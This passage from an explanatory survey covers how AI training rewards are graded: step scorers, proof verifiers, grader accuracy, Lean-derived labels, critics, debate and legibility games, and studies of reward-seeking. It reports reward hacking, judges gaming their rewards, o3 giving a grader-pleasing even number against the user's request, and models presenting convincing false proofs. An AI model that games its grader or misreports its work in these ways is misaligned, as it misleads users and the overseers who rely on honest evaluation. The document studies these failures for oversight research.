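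Step scores are also open to reward hacking. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on them can exploit the reward model's quirks without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned step scorer brings back the weakness that verifiable rewards had removed. How the scores are combined also matters. Averaging separate scores for each step would give the driver's wrong solution 75%, because three of its four statements are true, and a policy could raise the average by adding true but useless steps. Counting everything after the first mistake as incorrect lowers the score to 25%, but a policy could still raise it by adding such steps before the mistake.

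Step reward models transferred poorly too. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites tests in which they typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than language models that were simply told to criticise each step.

Final-answer rewards, meanwhile, took language models from poor results to near-perfect scores on leading answer-based competitions within a year, as Shao, Luo and colleagues recount in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). Developers who could use these rewards had little reason to pay for step labels. Researchers have since extended step scoring to science, medicine and, in *BioPRM* (2026), laboratory protocols in biology. But *PRO-Step* notes that most of the work still concerns formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct.

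### Training a grader for proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2*, from November 2025, returns to grading the reasoning because a proof can't be graded any other way. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a language model called the verifier to grade proofs, then used its scores as the reward for a policy that writes proofs.

The team collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for a proof and had an earlier model attempt them. Mathematicians scored a sample of the attempts. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a proof with sound logic but minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The verifier had to write a critique listing any problems and then give its own score. Its reward was

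format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|)

where format is 1 if the output follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert scored 0 therefore earns half the reward.

This reward has the same weakness as checking final answers. If the expert gave a proof 0, the verifier gets full reward for writing 0, even if the error it describes doesn't exist. So the mathematicians also graded the critiques 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the problems described were real and justified the score. The team trained another model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade for the critique. Average critique quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. But the meta-verifier produced both quality figures, and the verifier was trained to score well on its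 grades, so some of the rise may come from the verifier learning what this grader scores highly, not from better critiques.

### Rewarding honest self-assessment

A good grader doesn't make the policy a good judge of its own work. When Shao and colleagues asked a policy to write a proof and then assess it, the policy tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the assessment part of the reward:

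reward = format × (0.76 × verifier's score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-score × quality of self-critique)

The accuracy term is 1 minus the distance between the policy's score for its own proof and the verifier's. The meta-verifier judges the self-critique. With the right format and a perfect self-critique, the possible rewards include these:

| Verifier's score | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
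| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A policy that admits its proof failed gets some reward, but much less than it would for a correct proof, so its best strategy is to find and fix its mistakes before it finishes. The second row shows a limit of treating agreement with the verifier as honesty. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw, a policy that reports the flaw loses 0.24, while one that claims a perfect proof gets full reward.

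As the policy improved, its mistakes became harder for people to find, and labelling new proofs took longer. The team first gave the mathematicians several of the verifier's critiques to review, then automated the labelling. For each new proof, the verifier writes many independent critiques. If a critique reports a problem, the meta-verifier assesses that critique several times, and the majority result determines whether the problem is confirmed. If enough confirmed critiques give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no reported problem is confirmed, the proof gets 1. Any other proof goes to an expert or is left out.

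This procedure replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' in quality checks. It relies on a reported flaw being easier to check than to find. Suppose each critique has a 20% chance of finding the real flaw in a proof. If the critiques were independent, the chance that all 64 missed it would be less than one in a million. But if the verifier never recognises the flaw, more critiques won't help, and the next verifier would be trained on an automatic label that wrongly marks the proof as correct.

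The results suggest that such blind spots were uncommon on contest problems. For each problem, the system wrote 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each, then revised the best proofs. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, up to a limit of 16 rounds. Mathematicians, not the verifier, graded the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90. The proof for every fully solved problem had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the system had usually found the real flaws in its own proof. The scores reflect both better training and a lot of computation, and they don't show how much each contributed.

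### How accurate are the graders?

Even experts don't always give the same proof the same score. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had five people with strong contest backgrounds grade 435 model-written proofs from 0 to 7. When more than one person graded a proof, their scores were within one point 87.5% of the time. Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025), in *IMProofBench*, used research-level problems and a scale from 0 to 3. In a small test, their graders gave exactly the same score 56.2% of the time and were within one point 89.6% of the time. On this scale, one point separates a complete proof from major progress, so the choice of grader can decide whether a problem counts as solved.

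Language models tend to grade proofs too generously. Ma and colleagues tested six, and all of them scored proofs too high, by 0.9 to 2.6 points on average, when they had no reference solution or marking scheme. The team's best grader, ProofGrader, receives both and combines several runs. Its scores differed from the experts' by 0.926 points on average. When it chose the best of 16 proofs, the chosen proofs averaged 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 when the experts' scores were used to choose and 2.48 with a simple grader that only marked proofs right or wrong. That is a good result for contest problems, but a new problem has no reference solution.

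A grader can also rank models well while being unreliable about single proofs. Luong and colleagues built an automatic grader. On their advanced problems, its average scores for 14 models correlated at 0.93 with the experts' averages. In a separate test without reference solutions, the best model put only 54% of proofs into the right one of four categories. Errors on single proofs can cancel out in an average, but reinforcement learning makes the overrated proofs more common.

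Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, from July 2026, tested models as graders on 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts had marked the errors and distinguished fatal ones from slips that a small correction would repair. These are some of the results:

| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons |
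|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 had a false positive rate of 62%. If 30 of 100 proofs were valid, it would accept 29 of them along with 43 invalid ones, so most of the proofs it rewarded would be invalid. GPT-5.5 would accept 24 valid proofs and 19 invalid ones. The benchmark is harder than a random sample because Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which an earlier automatic grader had given conflicting verdicts. The last column shows that correct rejections often came with the wrong explanation, which confirms DeepSeek's concern about critiques.

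Kong and colleagues trained their own grader on about 2,000 expert annotations, with a reward for the quality of its explanations. The grader checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every check. If each check had an independent 40% chance of finding a fatal error, a proof with such an error would be accepted less than 2% of the time. The rule also rejects more valid proofs than a single check would. If each check had an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a valid proof, about a third of valid proofs would be rejected. This is often a good trade for a training reward, because a policy can learn from fewer accepted proofs but will learn to reproduce any errors the grader accepts. The grader scored 82.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines accuracy on valid and invalid proofs, well ahead of GPT-5.5 on the same held-out set.

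The errors that remain are often hard for people to see, too. Schmitt and colleagues found that models almost never reported being stuck on a research problem and tended to offer a convincing but incorrect proof instead. A typical proof contained a single false claim or extra assumption that made the problem much easier, introduced with a phrase such as "well-known result". Different models sometimes made the same false step independently, so agreement among several graders can be falsely reassuring. The researchers found no evidence that the models had recognised the mistakes and hidden them.

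By October 2026, AI systems were writing proofs of long-standing open problems. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) describe checking such proofs as a growing bottleneck. They tested four commercial models' ability to grade the IMO-level proofs that Luong's team had collected, without reference solutions. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on fully correct proofs and its accuracy on all others, ranged from 80.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 85.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. On Hard2Verify, a set of proofs chosen because they are hard to check, Fable 5.1 scored 86.0%. Models with these error rates are useful for screening proofs, but they would accept many flawed proofs that a heavily optimized policy could learn to produce.

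### Labels from a proof checker

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that mechanically checks whether each step of a proof follows. The proof must be in Lean's formal language, and translating an ordinary proof usually takes expert effort. *LeanPRM* avoids the translation by having a Claude model write every step in both English and Lean, with no feedback on whether the Lean version works. Lean then finds the first step that fails. *LeanPRM* labels the steps before it "correct" and labels that step and all later ones "incorrect". Another call to a model discards proofs that failed only because of faulty Lean code. A smaller model then trains on only the English steps and their labels.

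The procedure gave 152,005 step labels for 10,634 proofs with no human annotation. The training reward for the smaller model guards against lazy labelling. When a proof contains an error, the main part of the reward is

share of correct steps labelled correct × share of incorrect steps labelled incorrect

A grader that called every step correct would get zero for this part, because the second factor would be zero.

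Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on these Lean labels and another on the human labels of PRM800K, for the same number of updates. On 200 new proofs made in the same way as the Lean training data, the copy trained on Lean labels marked every step correctly 74.7% of the time, compared with 60.3% for the copy trained on PRM800K. It also did better on three of four outside benchmarks, all but a set of short solutions similar to those in PRM800K. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the Lean data consists of proofs while PRM800K consists of solutions to problems with final answers. The practical benefit was small. When the Lean-trained model chose among 16 IMO-level proofs, its choice was correct 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

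Labels from Lean are also uncertain, especially when they mark a proof as incorrect. A proof that passes is very likely sound, and when Claude Opus 5 reviewed 52 such proofs without seeing the labels, it disputed only one. But when it reviewed 47 proofs labelled incorrect, it found no error in 20 of them. Sound mathematics can fail in Lean because of a badly chosen command, so the researchers removed the types of failure where this was most common. In each of the two largest remaining types, Opus 5 judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound. Wrong labels may help explain why all four commercial models mislabelled the same 26 of the 200 test proofs, although the models may also tend to make the same mistakes.

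### What formal checking leaves to people

If a policy writes its whole proof in Lean, Lean checks the steps, so people don't need to grade them. People still have to decide whether the formal statement means what they intended. For example, a policy could define the driver's average speed as the mean of the two speeds and give a valid proof that it is 45 mph. Noticing that this definition is wrong takes the same understanding of average speed that the hurried rater failed to apply.

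When the proof is in English, someone must also choose how much detail it needs. *LeanPRM* counts a true but unjustified step as an error, whereas the benchmark on which it lost to PRM800K does so only if the omission affects whether the solution is valid. Readers of a textbook and referees of a research paper would expect different amounts of detail, and Lean can't determine which standard is right.

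Most arguments can't be formalized in Lean. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest that other exact checks, such as test suites for code and simulators for science, could supply labels for parts of an argument. For a legal opinion or a historical explanation, a program might confirm that a quotation is genuine or a date is right. A rater would still have to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

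## Does giving raters help make their judgement harder to fool?

When a person has to judge an argument, the developer can help them. The hurried rater in the driver's example only needed someone to point out that the driver spends twice as long at the slow speed. Most proposals for such help rely on the same assumption as DeepSeek's checks on its own verifier, that a reported flaw is easier to check than to find. Researchers call this field scalable oversight because they want people to be able to supervise models whose work they could no longer judge alone.

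### Models that write critiques

The simplest way to help raters is to give them a list of possible faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained OpenAI language models to imitate people's critiques of short summaries. Annotators then looked for faults in new summaries, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques, with no time limit. Those with critiques found about 50% more faults. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for annotators working alone, and gave them an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

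Lower ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, because the annotators may have accepted bad critiques. To check, the team had people write summaries with a deliberate, subtle flaw. Annotators found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The people who wrote these summaries judged 71% of the critiques from annotators with help to be valid, compared with 73% of those from annotators without it, so the help didn't make annotators much more credulous. But annotators with help still missed more than half of the planted flaws, and most of the extra faults they found were minor.

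Saunders and colleagues also found that a model can often detect that a summary is flawed without being able to state the flaw. Larger models wrote better critiques of their own work, even though that work was harder to criticise. But the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them did not clearly shrink as models got larger.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to computer code and trained the critic with RLHF. Since a convincing complaint about correct code might earn a high reward, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug, then compared critiques of the altered program. Because they knew of at least one real bug that a good critique should mention, they relied less on how plausible a critique sounded.

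The resulting model, CriticGPT, caught many more inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On programs with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The researchers think people did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and also because they didn't know some of the code libraries.

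CriticGPT also reported more trivial faults and more bugs that didn't exist than people did. A longer critique is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to contain a false claim. The researchers controlled this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length modifier × number of passages criticised

A larger modifier gives more thorough critiques with more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would produce the best training data.

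When reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them, their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than reviewers produced alone. Reviewers mostly filtered the comments, often deleting them but less often adding new ones.

The team also tried the critic on ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had called flawless. Most weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. Without critiques, a second person gave such answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. This comparison probably overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers where it reported a problem, and some reviewers may have believed an invented one.

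*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found a similar trade-off when 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Three AI reviewers raised more significant issues than the top-rated human reviewer. But the human's points were correct 92.3% of the time, and the AI reviewers' rates were 6 to 10 percentage points lower.

Because of the expense, McAleese and colleagues didn't train a policy on ratings from people who had used the critic. They assume that catching more bugs leads to a better policy, but warn that a critic may introduce new, consistent biases, which could make the policy worse.

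### When the help misleads

A bad critique can also turn a correct judgement into a wrong one. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes two cases where all three raters without help were right and all three with help were wrong. In one, raters compared two replies in a conversation. The assistance included an objection that one reply's closing questions about a movie seemed out of place. All three raters who saw this objection chose the other reply, one with full confidence, but the person who had taken part in the conversation preferred the reply with the questions. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

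People may also get the least reliable help on the cases where they need it most. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked facts that an AI system was less confident about, and could use the same system as an assistant. On these facts, the system's own verdicts were significantly less accurate than the raters'. Its search results might still help a rater who can ignore its verdicts.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) examined judges who know that the AI assistant is usually right, and concluded from two studies that giving them meaningful help isn't straightforward. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and a judge who has seen the AI's answer may already believe it.

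### Rewarding a judge for giving people's reasons

People's critiques can also be used to train the LLM judges that replace human raters. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that such judges often reach the right preference for bad reasons, and propose rewarding the reasons as well. The judge gets 0 for choosing the wrong answer and 1 for choosing the right one, plus a bonus if its main points also match those in a person's written critique.

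The match is measured by

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the judge's points that the person also made, and recall is the share of the person's points that the judge made. The bonus requires an F1 above 0.5. Suppose a person makes two points. A judge that makes both of them and two others has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67, so it gets the bonus. If it makes eight other points instead of two, its F1 falls to 0.33 and it doesn't get the bonus.

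Simply asking a language model whether the judge's critique is sound worked badly. On a small sample of 49 examples that the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-5-mini was right 49% of the time when asked directly and 86% when it compared the critique's main points with a person's.

Adding the bonus raised a small judge's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, which doesn't match its scores on the individual benchmarks.) The gain was larger when the judge had to choose the best of eight programs. A judge trained only on preferences chose a correct program 75.0% of the time, slightly below the 77.1% that the programming model achieved without selection. The judge trained on reasons as well chose a correct one 86.0% of the time. On mathematics problems the two judges differed by less than two points.

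The judges also found ways to game the reward. In an early version that measured only recall, they listed a very large number of criticisms so that some would match the person's. Their reward rose while their benchmark results got worse. F1 discourages this, but after longer training the judges began to repeat the same criticism many times. Their reward for reasons rose while their preferences became less accurate. A model compares the critiques, and the researchers then told it to check for repetition first.

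Few datasets include written critiques, so the team trained another model to predict the bonus where there were none. That model became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed during training, unless the team kept updating it on new examples. The method also depends on the quality of people's reasons. If a rater prefers the 45 mph response "because it checks its answer", the judge will earn the bonus for giving the same reason.

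### Two sides instead of one

A critic can make a false accusation that no one rebuts, whereas debate gives an opponent the chance to rebut it. In the form that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides which made the better case. The proposal assumes that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. It used difficult questions about science fiction stories from QuALITY, which Wen and colleagues also used. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, could read the story, and each defended one of two answers. The judge couldn't read the story, but the debaters could show short quotations that the software marked as genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned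 a single adviser, who could read the story and defended the wrong answer half the time.

Judges chose correctly 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing one adviser. If debate had no effect, a difference this large would occur about 4% of the time. Debates were also about a third shorter. Advisers who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. About half of the mistakes with an adviser happened because the judge never got the adviser to reveal the important passage, which an opponent in a debate has a reason to point out.

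When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage. Accuracy was 78% with debate and 80% with a single adviser. GPT-4 argued so badly for wrong answers that judges caught it 87% of the time, and it often repeated quotations in debates. Debate did help in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, where Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a newer version of GPT-4 and kept the most persuasive of 16 candidate arguments at each turn.

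| Experts and judges | Correct after a debate | Correct after one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 experts, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% |
| More persuasive GPT-4 experts, human judges (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% |
| More persuasive GPT-4 experts, language-model judge (Khan and colleagues) | 76% | 54% |

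Without hearing any expert, the people in the second study were right 60% of the time and the language model 48%. Letting human judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy.

Michael and colleagues describe the single adviser as a worst case of RLHF, because it defends a wrong answer half the time, more often than an ordinary chatbot would. A developer who replaced ordinary ratings with debates might therefore gain less than ten points.

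### Why persuasion helped in a debate

Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. This seems to contradict the experiments in which a reward for persuasion made models less accurate. The difference is that a debate makes both sides more persuasive, so the judge's accuracy depends on which side gains more. If E is a debater's skill rating when defending a particular answer, then

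P(judge chooses the correct answer) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(E_correct − E_wrong)/400))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula on the scale that chess players use. If the debater with the correct answer is rated 100 points higher, the judge is right 64% of the time, and if the gap is 200 points, 76% of the time. Raising both ratings equally doesn't change the judge's accuracy. In the experiment, the gap grew as the debaters became more persuasive, probably because the story contains more support for the correct answer and more evidence against the wrong one.

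With a single adviser, the judge's accuracy is the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones, for an accuracy of 75%. If more persuasive arguments raise the first rate to 92% but lower the second to 40%, accuracy falls to 66%. Khan and colleagues saw this pattern with a language-model judge. They suggest that the models were already good at defending correct answers, so selection improved their arguments more when they defended wrong ones. Like the single adviser, the prosecutors at the simulated Old Bailey had nobody to contradict them.

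Debate therefore gives a policy that can choose its own answer an incentive to choose the correct one, because the correct answer is easier to defend against an informed opponent. But the evidence comes from lightly optimized debaters, and a long run of reinforcement learning might produce dishonest tactics that these debaters never used.

The quotations also matter because, as Khan and colleagues point out, a debater could invent another version of the story if there were no tool to verify them. They also note that their debaters had more information than the judges but not necessarily more ability. With a hard proof, the gap can be in ability, because a judge can read every line and still not follow the argument.

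### Debates about harder subjects

Other trials with people have had less consistent results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard reading questions. A more recent trial, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), replaced stories with ten scientific and technological discoveries that required expert knowledge. It recorded what judges believed before each debate, so that existing knowledge wouldn't count as a benefit of debate. Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6% correct, but the weaker language models that also served as judges didn't improve.

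The gain is about 16 points, but the judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time. The paper also reports that the benefit extended to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The statistical test doesn't support that claim, because its p-value was 1.0, the highest possible value.

Language models have done better as judges when debate supplies a training reward. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training reduced reward hacking in their mathematics experiment. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also uses debate to label rewards. The judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument about the answer. The paper cites Engels and colleagues, who tested four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate succeeded most often for a given difference in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the stronger system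 improved.

### Flaws that nobody can find

The main theoretical objection to debate is that a dishonest debater can hide a flaw from both the opponent and the judge. In many versions of debate, one side breaks its claim into smaller claims and the other picks one to attack. They repeat this until the dispute is small enough for a person to settle. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that dishonest debaters could defeat this method by breaking an easy question into claims that were too hard to check. Such obfuscated arguments came up naturally in experiments.

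Suppose an argument for a false conclusion depends on 100 claims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. The honest debater knows the argument is wrong but has to choose one claim to attack, and 99 times out of 100 will choose a true one. The judge then sees the attack fail and accepts the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by changing the opponent's task. One model, the prover, breaks the problem into claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each claim a probability of being true. The prover must then challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

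In the example, the estimator can give each of the 100 claims a probability of 99%. This implies that about one of them is false, so the argument fails. The prover can't tell which one is false either, so 99% is a fair estimate. The prover therefore gains nothing on average by disputing any of the claims, and the estimator wins without finding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can do this with computing effort comparable to the prover's, even when the claims are obfuscated.

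The drawback is that some correct arguments also lose. Even if all 100 claims are true and the prover can show it, a dishonest estimator might give each one 99%. The prover has little to dispute, because each estimate is off by only one percentage point, but together the small doubts are enough to defeat the argument. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only what the paper calls stable arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of their parts. A program with many overlapping tests can be stable, because no single test matters much. A long proof in which every step is necessary looks unstable, unless the prover can find another way to divide it.

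Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability reasonable for fuzzy human judgements, since an argument that combines many imprecise claims very precisely deserves suspicion. This reasoning is more persuasive for policy or history than for mathematics. The result is a theorem about idealised players rather than a test with trained models, and it assumes people judge the smallest claims correctly. Three of the authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

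### Solutions that are easy to check

A developer can also train the policy itself to write solutions that people can check, instead of adding a critic or an opponent. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this property legibility in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first trained a GPT-4 model on school mathematics with a reward for the right answer and none for legibility. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate, especially on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably.

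To keep the solutions readable, the researchers trained two models against each other. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. A much larger model, the prover, wrote solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it had to convince the verifier with a correct solution, and in the sneaky role with a wrong one. Its reward, using the verifier's score relative to the average for other solutions to the same problem, was

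- the score, if the score was above average and the solution suited the role
- minus the score, if it was above average but the solution didn't suit the role
- −1, if it was not above average

After each round, the researchers added the latest solutions, including the sneaky ones, to the training data and trained a new verifier. The wrong solutions became subtler and the verifiers became harder to fool. In separate attacks, a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power could still be fooled until the fourth round. After one round of training, a verifier ten times larger than that one was not fooled by any attack within 8,000 training steps. But the method failed when the verifier was as large as the prover.

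Neither model was trained on human judgements, but the effect carried over to people. Over successive rounds, contractors checked the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as the starting model's, although the trained model solved more problems. The Decoder reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness. The sneaky solutions became harder for both people and the verifier to judge, but the result for people comes from a pilot study that the researchers say had design flaws.

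In the same pilot, Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover for the verifier's score alone, which is closer to ordinary RLHF. With this reward, people's accuracy didn't clearly change from round to round. The successful version used known answers to decide whether a solution was correct, so a developer can't apply it directly to the questions where human judgement is most needed. The researchers hope that training a model to write clearly on problems with known answers would also make it write clearly on others, but they trained on only one set of problems.

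Training the helpful prover to be legible also limited its accuracy. It ended up more accurate than the starting model but less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a legibility tax. They suspect they overestimated it, because the prover's solution was also its working, and making the working readable may have made it less effective.

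They suggest letting one model solve the problem without restrictions on how it does so, and training another to write up the result. Kim and Lee (2026) develop this idea in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They train a solver for correctness, leave it unchanged, and then train a "translator" to turn its solutions into a form that a weaker model can check. The solver no longer has to give up accuracy for readability. But the translator also receives the solver's wrong solutions, and translating those helps a rater only if the mistakes remain visible.

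## Do models learn to seek the grader's approval in general?

Better grading improves a policy's answers, but how far the improvement extends depends on what the policy has learned. It may have learned habits that happened to score well, such as numbering its steps, or to work out what its grader rewards and supply that. On the driver's question, a policy with the numbering habit gives everyone the same neat derivation. A policy that seeks approval might answer 45 mph to a hurried rater and 40 mph to one who will do the calculation, so an audit by careful raters would find nothing wrong with it.

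In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader internally and its behaviour depends on what it expects the grader to reward. The grader may be a reward model, an evaluation or a monitoring system. Reward hacking doesn't require reward-seeking, since a model can learn to mark difficult software tests as "skip" without representing a grader. A reward-seeking model can also behave well while the grader rewards good behaviour.

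In one example, a user asks a late training version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but the prompt also contains what looks like stray metadata describing a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons that it should give an even number, and answers 4. The researchers chose this transcript because it is striking, but the behaviour wasn't rare in tests designed to elicit it. In those tests, two versions of o3 wrote about their graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts and aimed 39 to 42% of their final actions at the grader.

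### A habit written out in words

Reinforcement learning stores what a model learns in billions of numbers, which makes a habit hard to tell from a general aim. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, optimized the model's instructions instead of those numbers. One language model attempted a task, and another read the attempts and their scores and proposed new instructions. Instructions that raised the score went into a pool for further revision.

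In one task, the model had to link two words, such as DEEP and NOWHERE, by a chain in which each neighbouring pair appears in a common phrase. It then had to list as many reasons as possible why each link might be invalid. "DEEP, DOWN, NOWHERE" has a good first link ("deep down") and a bad second one. An LLM judge read the whole response, including the self-criticism, and decided which links were valid, so honest criticism exposed the faults to the judge. High-scoring instructions often told the model to avoid or neutralise self-criticism, for example by asserting that every link was valid.

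Because the instructions were in English, another model could delete the offending parts. This lowered the judge's score but raised the true reward, which combined a score for the chain without its commentary and a score for genuine self-criticism.

Biddulph and Carroll also trained models on the same tasks by reinforcement learning. When models often exploited the reward, the optimized instructions revealed the trick more reliably than the trained models' written reasoning did. The comparison favours instructions somewhat, because the researchers chose tricks that a model can perform without writing out its reasoning. In most runs, they also told the optimizer to look for such tricks, although a smaller comparison suggests that instructions were easier to monitor even without this prompting.

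An instruction to call every link valid still gives the model a narrow habit, which helps only when a judge reads the model's comments on its own work. A general instruction, such as "Find out what the grader checks, and provide it", would help on almost any task. But the optimizer developed each set of instructions for a single task, so a general instruction gained no advantage from working on other tasks.

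### Why varied training could favour the aim

Suppose a developer runs 20 rounds of training, and each round doubles the weight of every strategy that earns reward on the task used. At the start, a habit suited to one task has 10,000 times the weight of reward-seeking. If all 20 rounds use that task, both weights double 20 times and the habit keeps its lead. If the developer spreads the same 20 rounds evenly over ten tasks, each with its own habit, the weight of each habit doubles only twice. Reward-seeking works on all ten tasks, so its weight still doubles 20 times and ends at about 26 times that of any one habit.

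Apollo Research's framework for the dynamics of reinforcement learning, developed with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, leads to the same prediction. For a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* had proposed this earlier from a toy model in which reward-seeking reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate if training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety it needs. The boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when initial rarity and variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

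The example with 20 rounds depends on strong assumptions. Reward-seeking has to carry over completely from one task to the next, while the habits must not carry over at all. Reward-seeking also has to gain weight at the same rate however rare it is, but in practice training can't reinforce a strategy that the model never tries.

The example also leaves out another general strategy, honestly trying to do the task, which gains the same advantage from variety. If every grader were perfect, honesty and reward-seeking would earn the same reward, and training would favor neither. Reward-seeking earns more where the grader makes mistakes. When a rater accepts 45 mph, this reinforces a wrong answer and also gives predicting the rater more reward than calculating the speed.

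Developers usually correct a model's bad habit by adding training examples where the habit scores poorly. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may not work against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will also score well on the new examples.

Training could favour general aims other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motivations are at least comparably plausible and carry different risks. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* groups them as motivations centred on performing well in training and evaluations. It describes the misbehaviour of current models, such as writing expected test answers into a program or downplaying problems, as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like the behaviour such an aim would produce. On that view, today's models have something between a collection of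 habits and a general aim.

### Teaching o3 what its grader wants

When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeker and an honest model behave identically. A researcher can tell them apart only by making the grader's wishes conflict with someone else's. Simply stating the conflict in the prompt is unreliable, because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. One model reasoned that it should follow the users' preference because that was what the graders would reward.

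The full paper on the o3 experiments, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes a way round this. The researchers used a language model to write thousands of fictional articles, memos and transcripts, then trained o3 on them as if they were ordinary text. One copy of o3 learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. Another copy learned the reverse. The documents described what the grader rewards and what users prefer, but not how AI models behave, so that o3 couldn't just imitate a model in the text.

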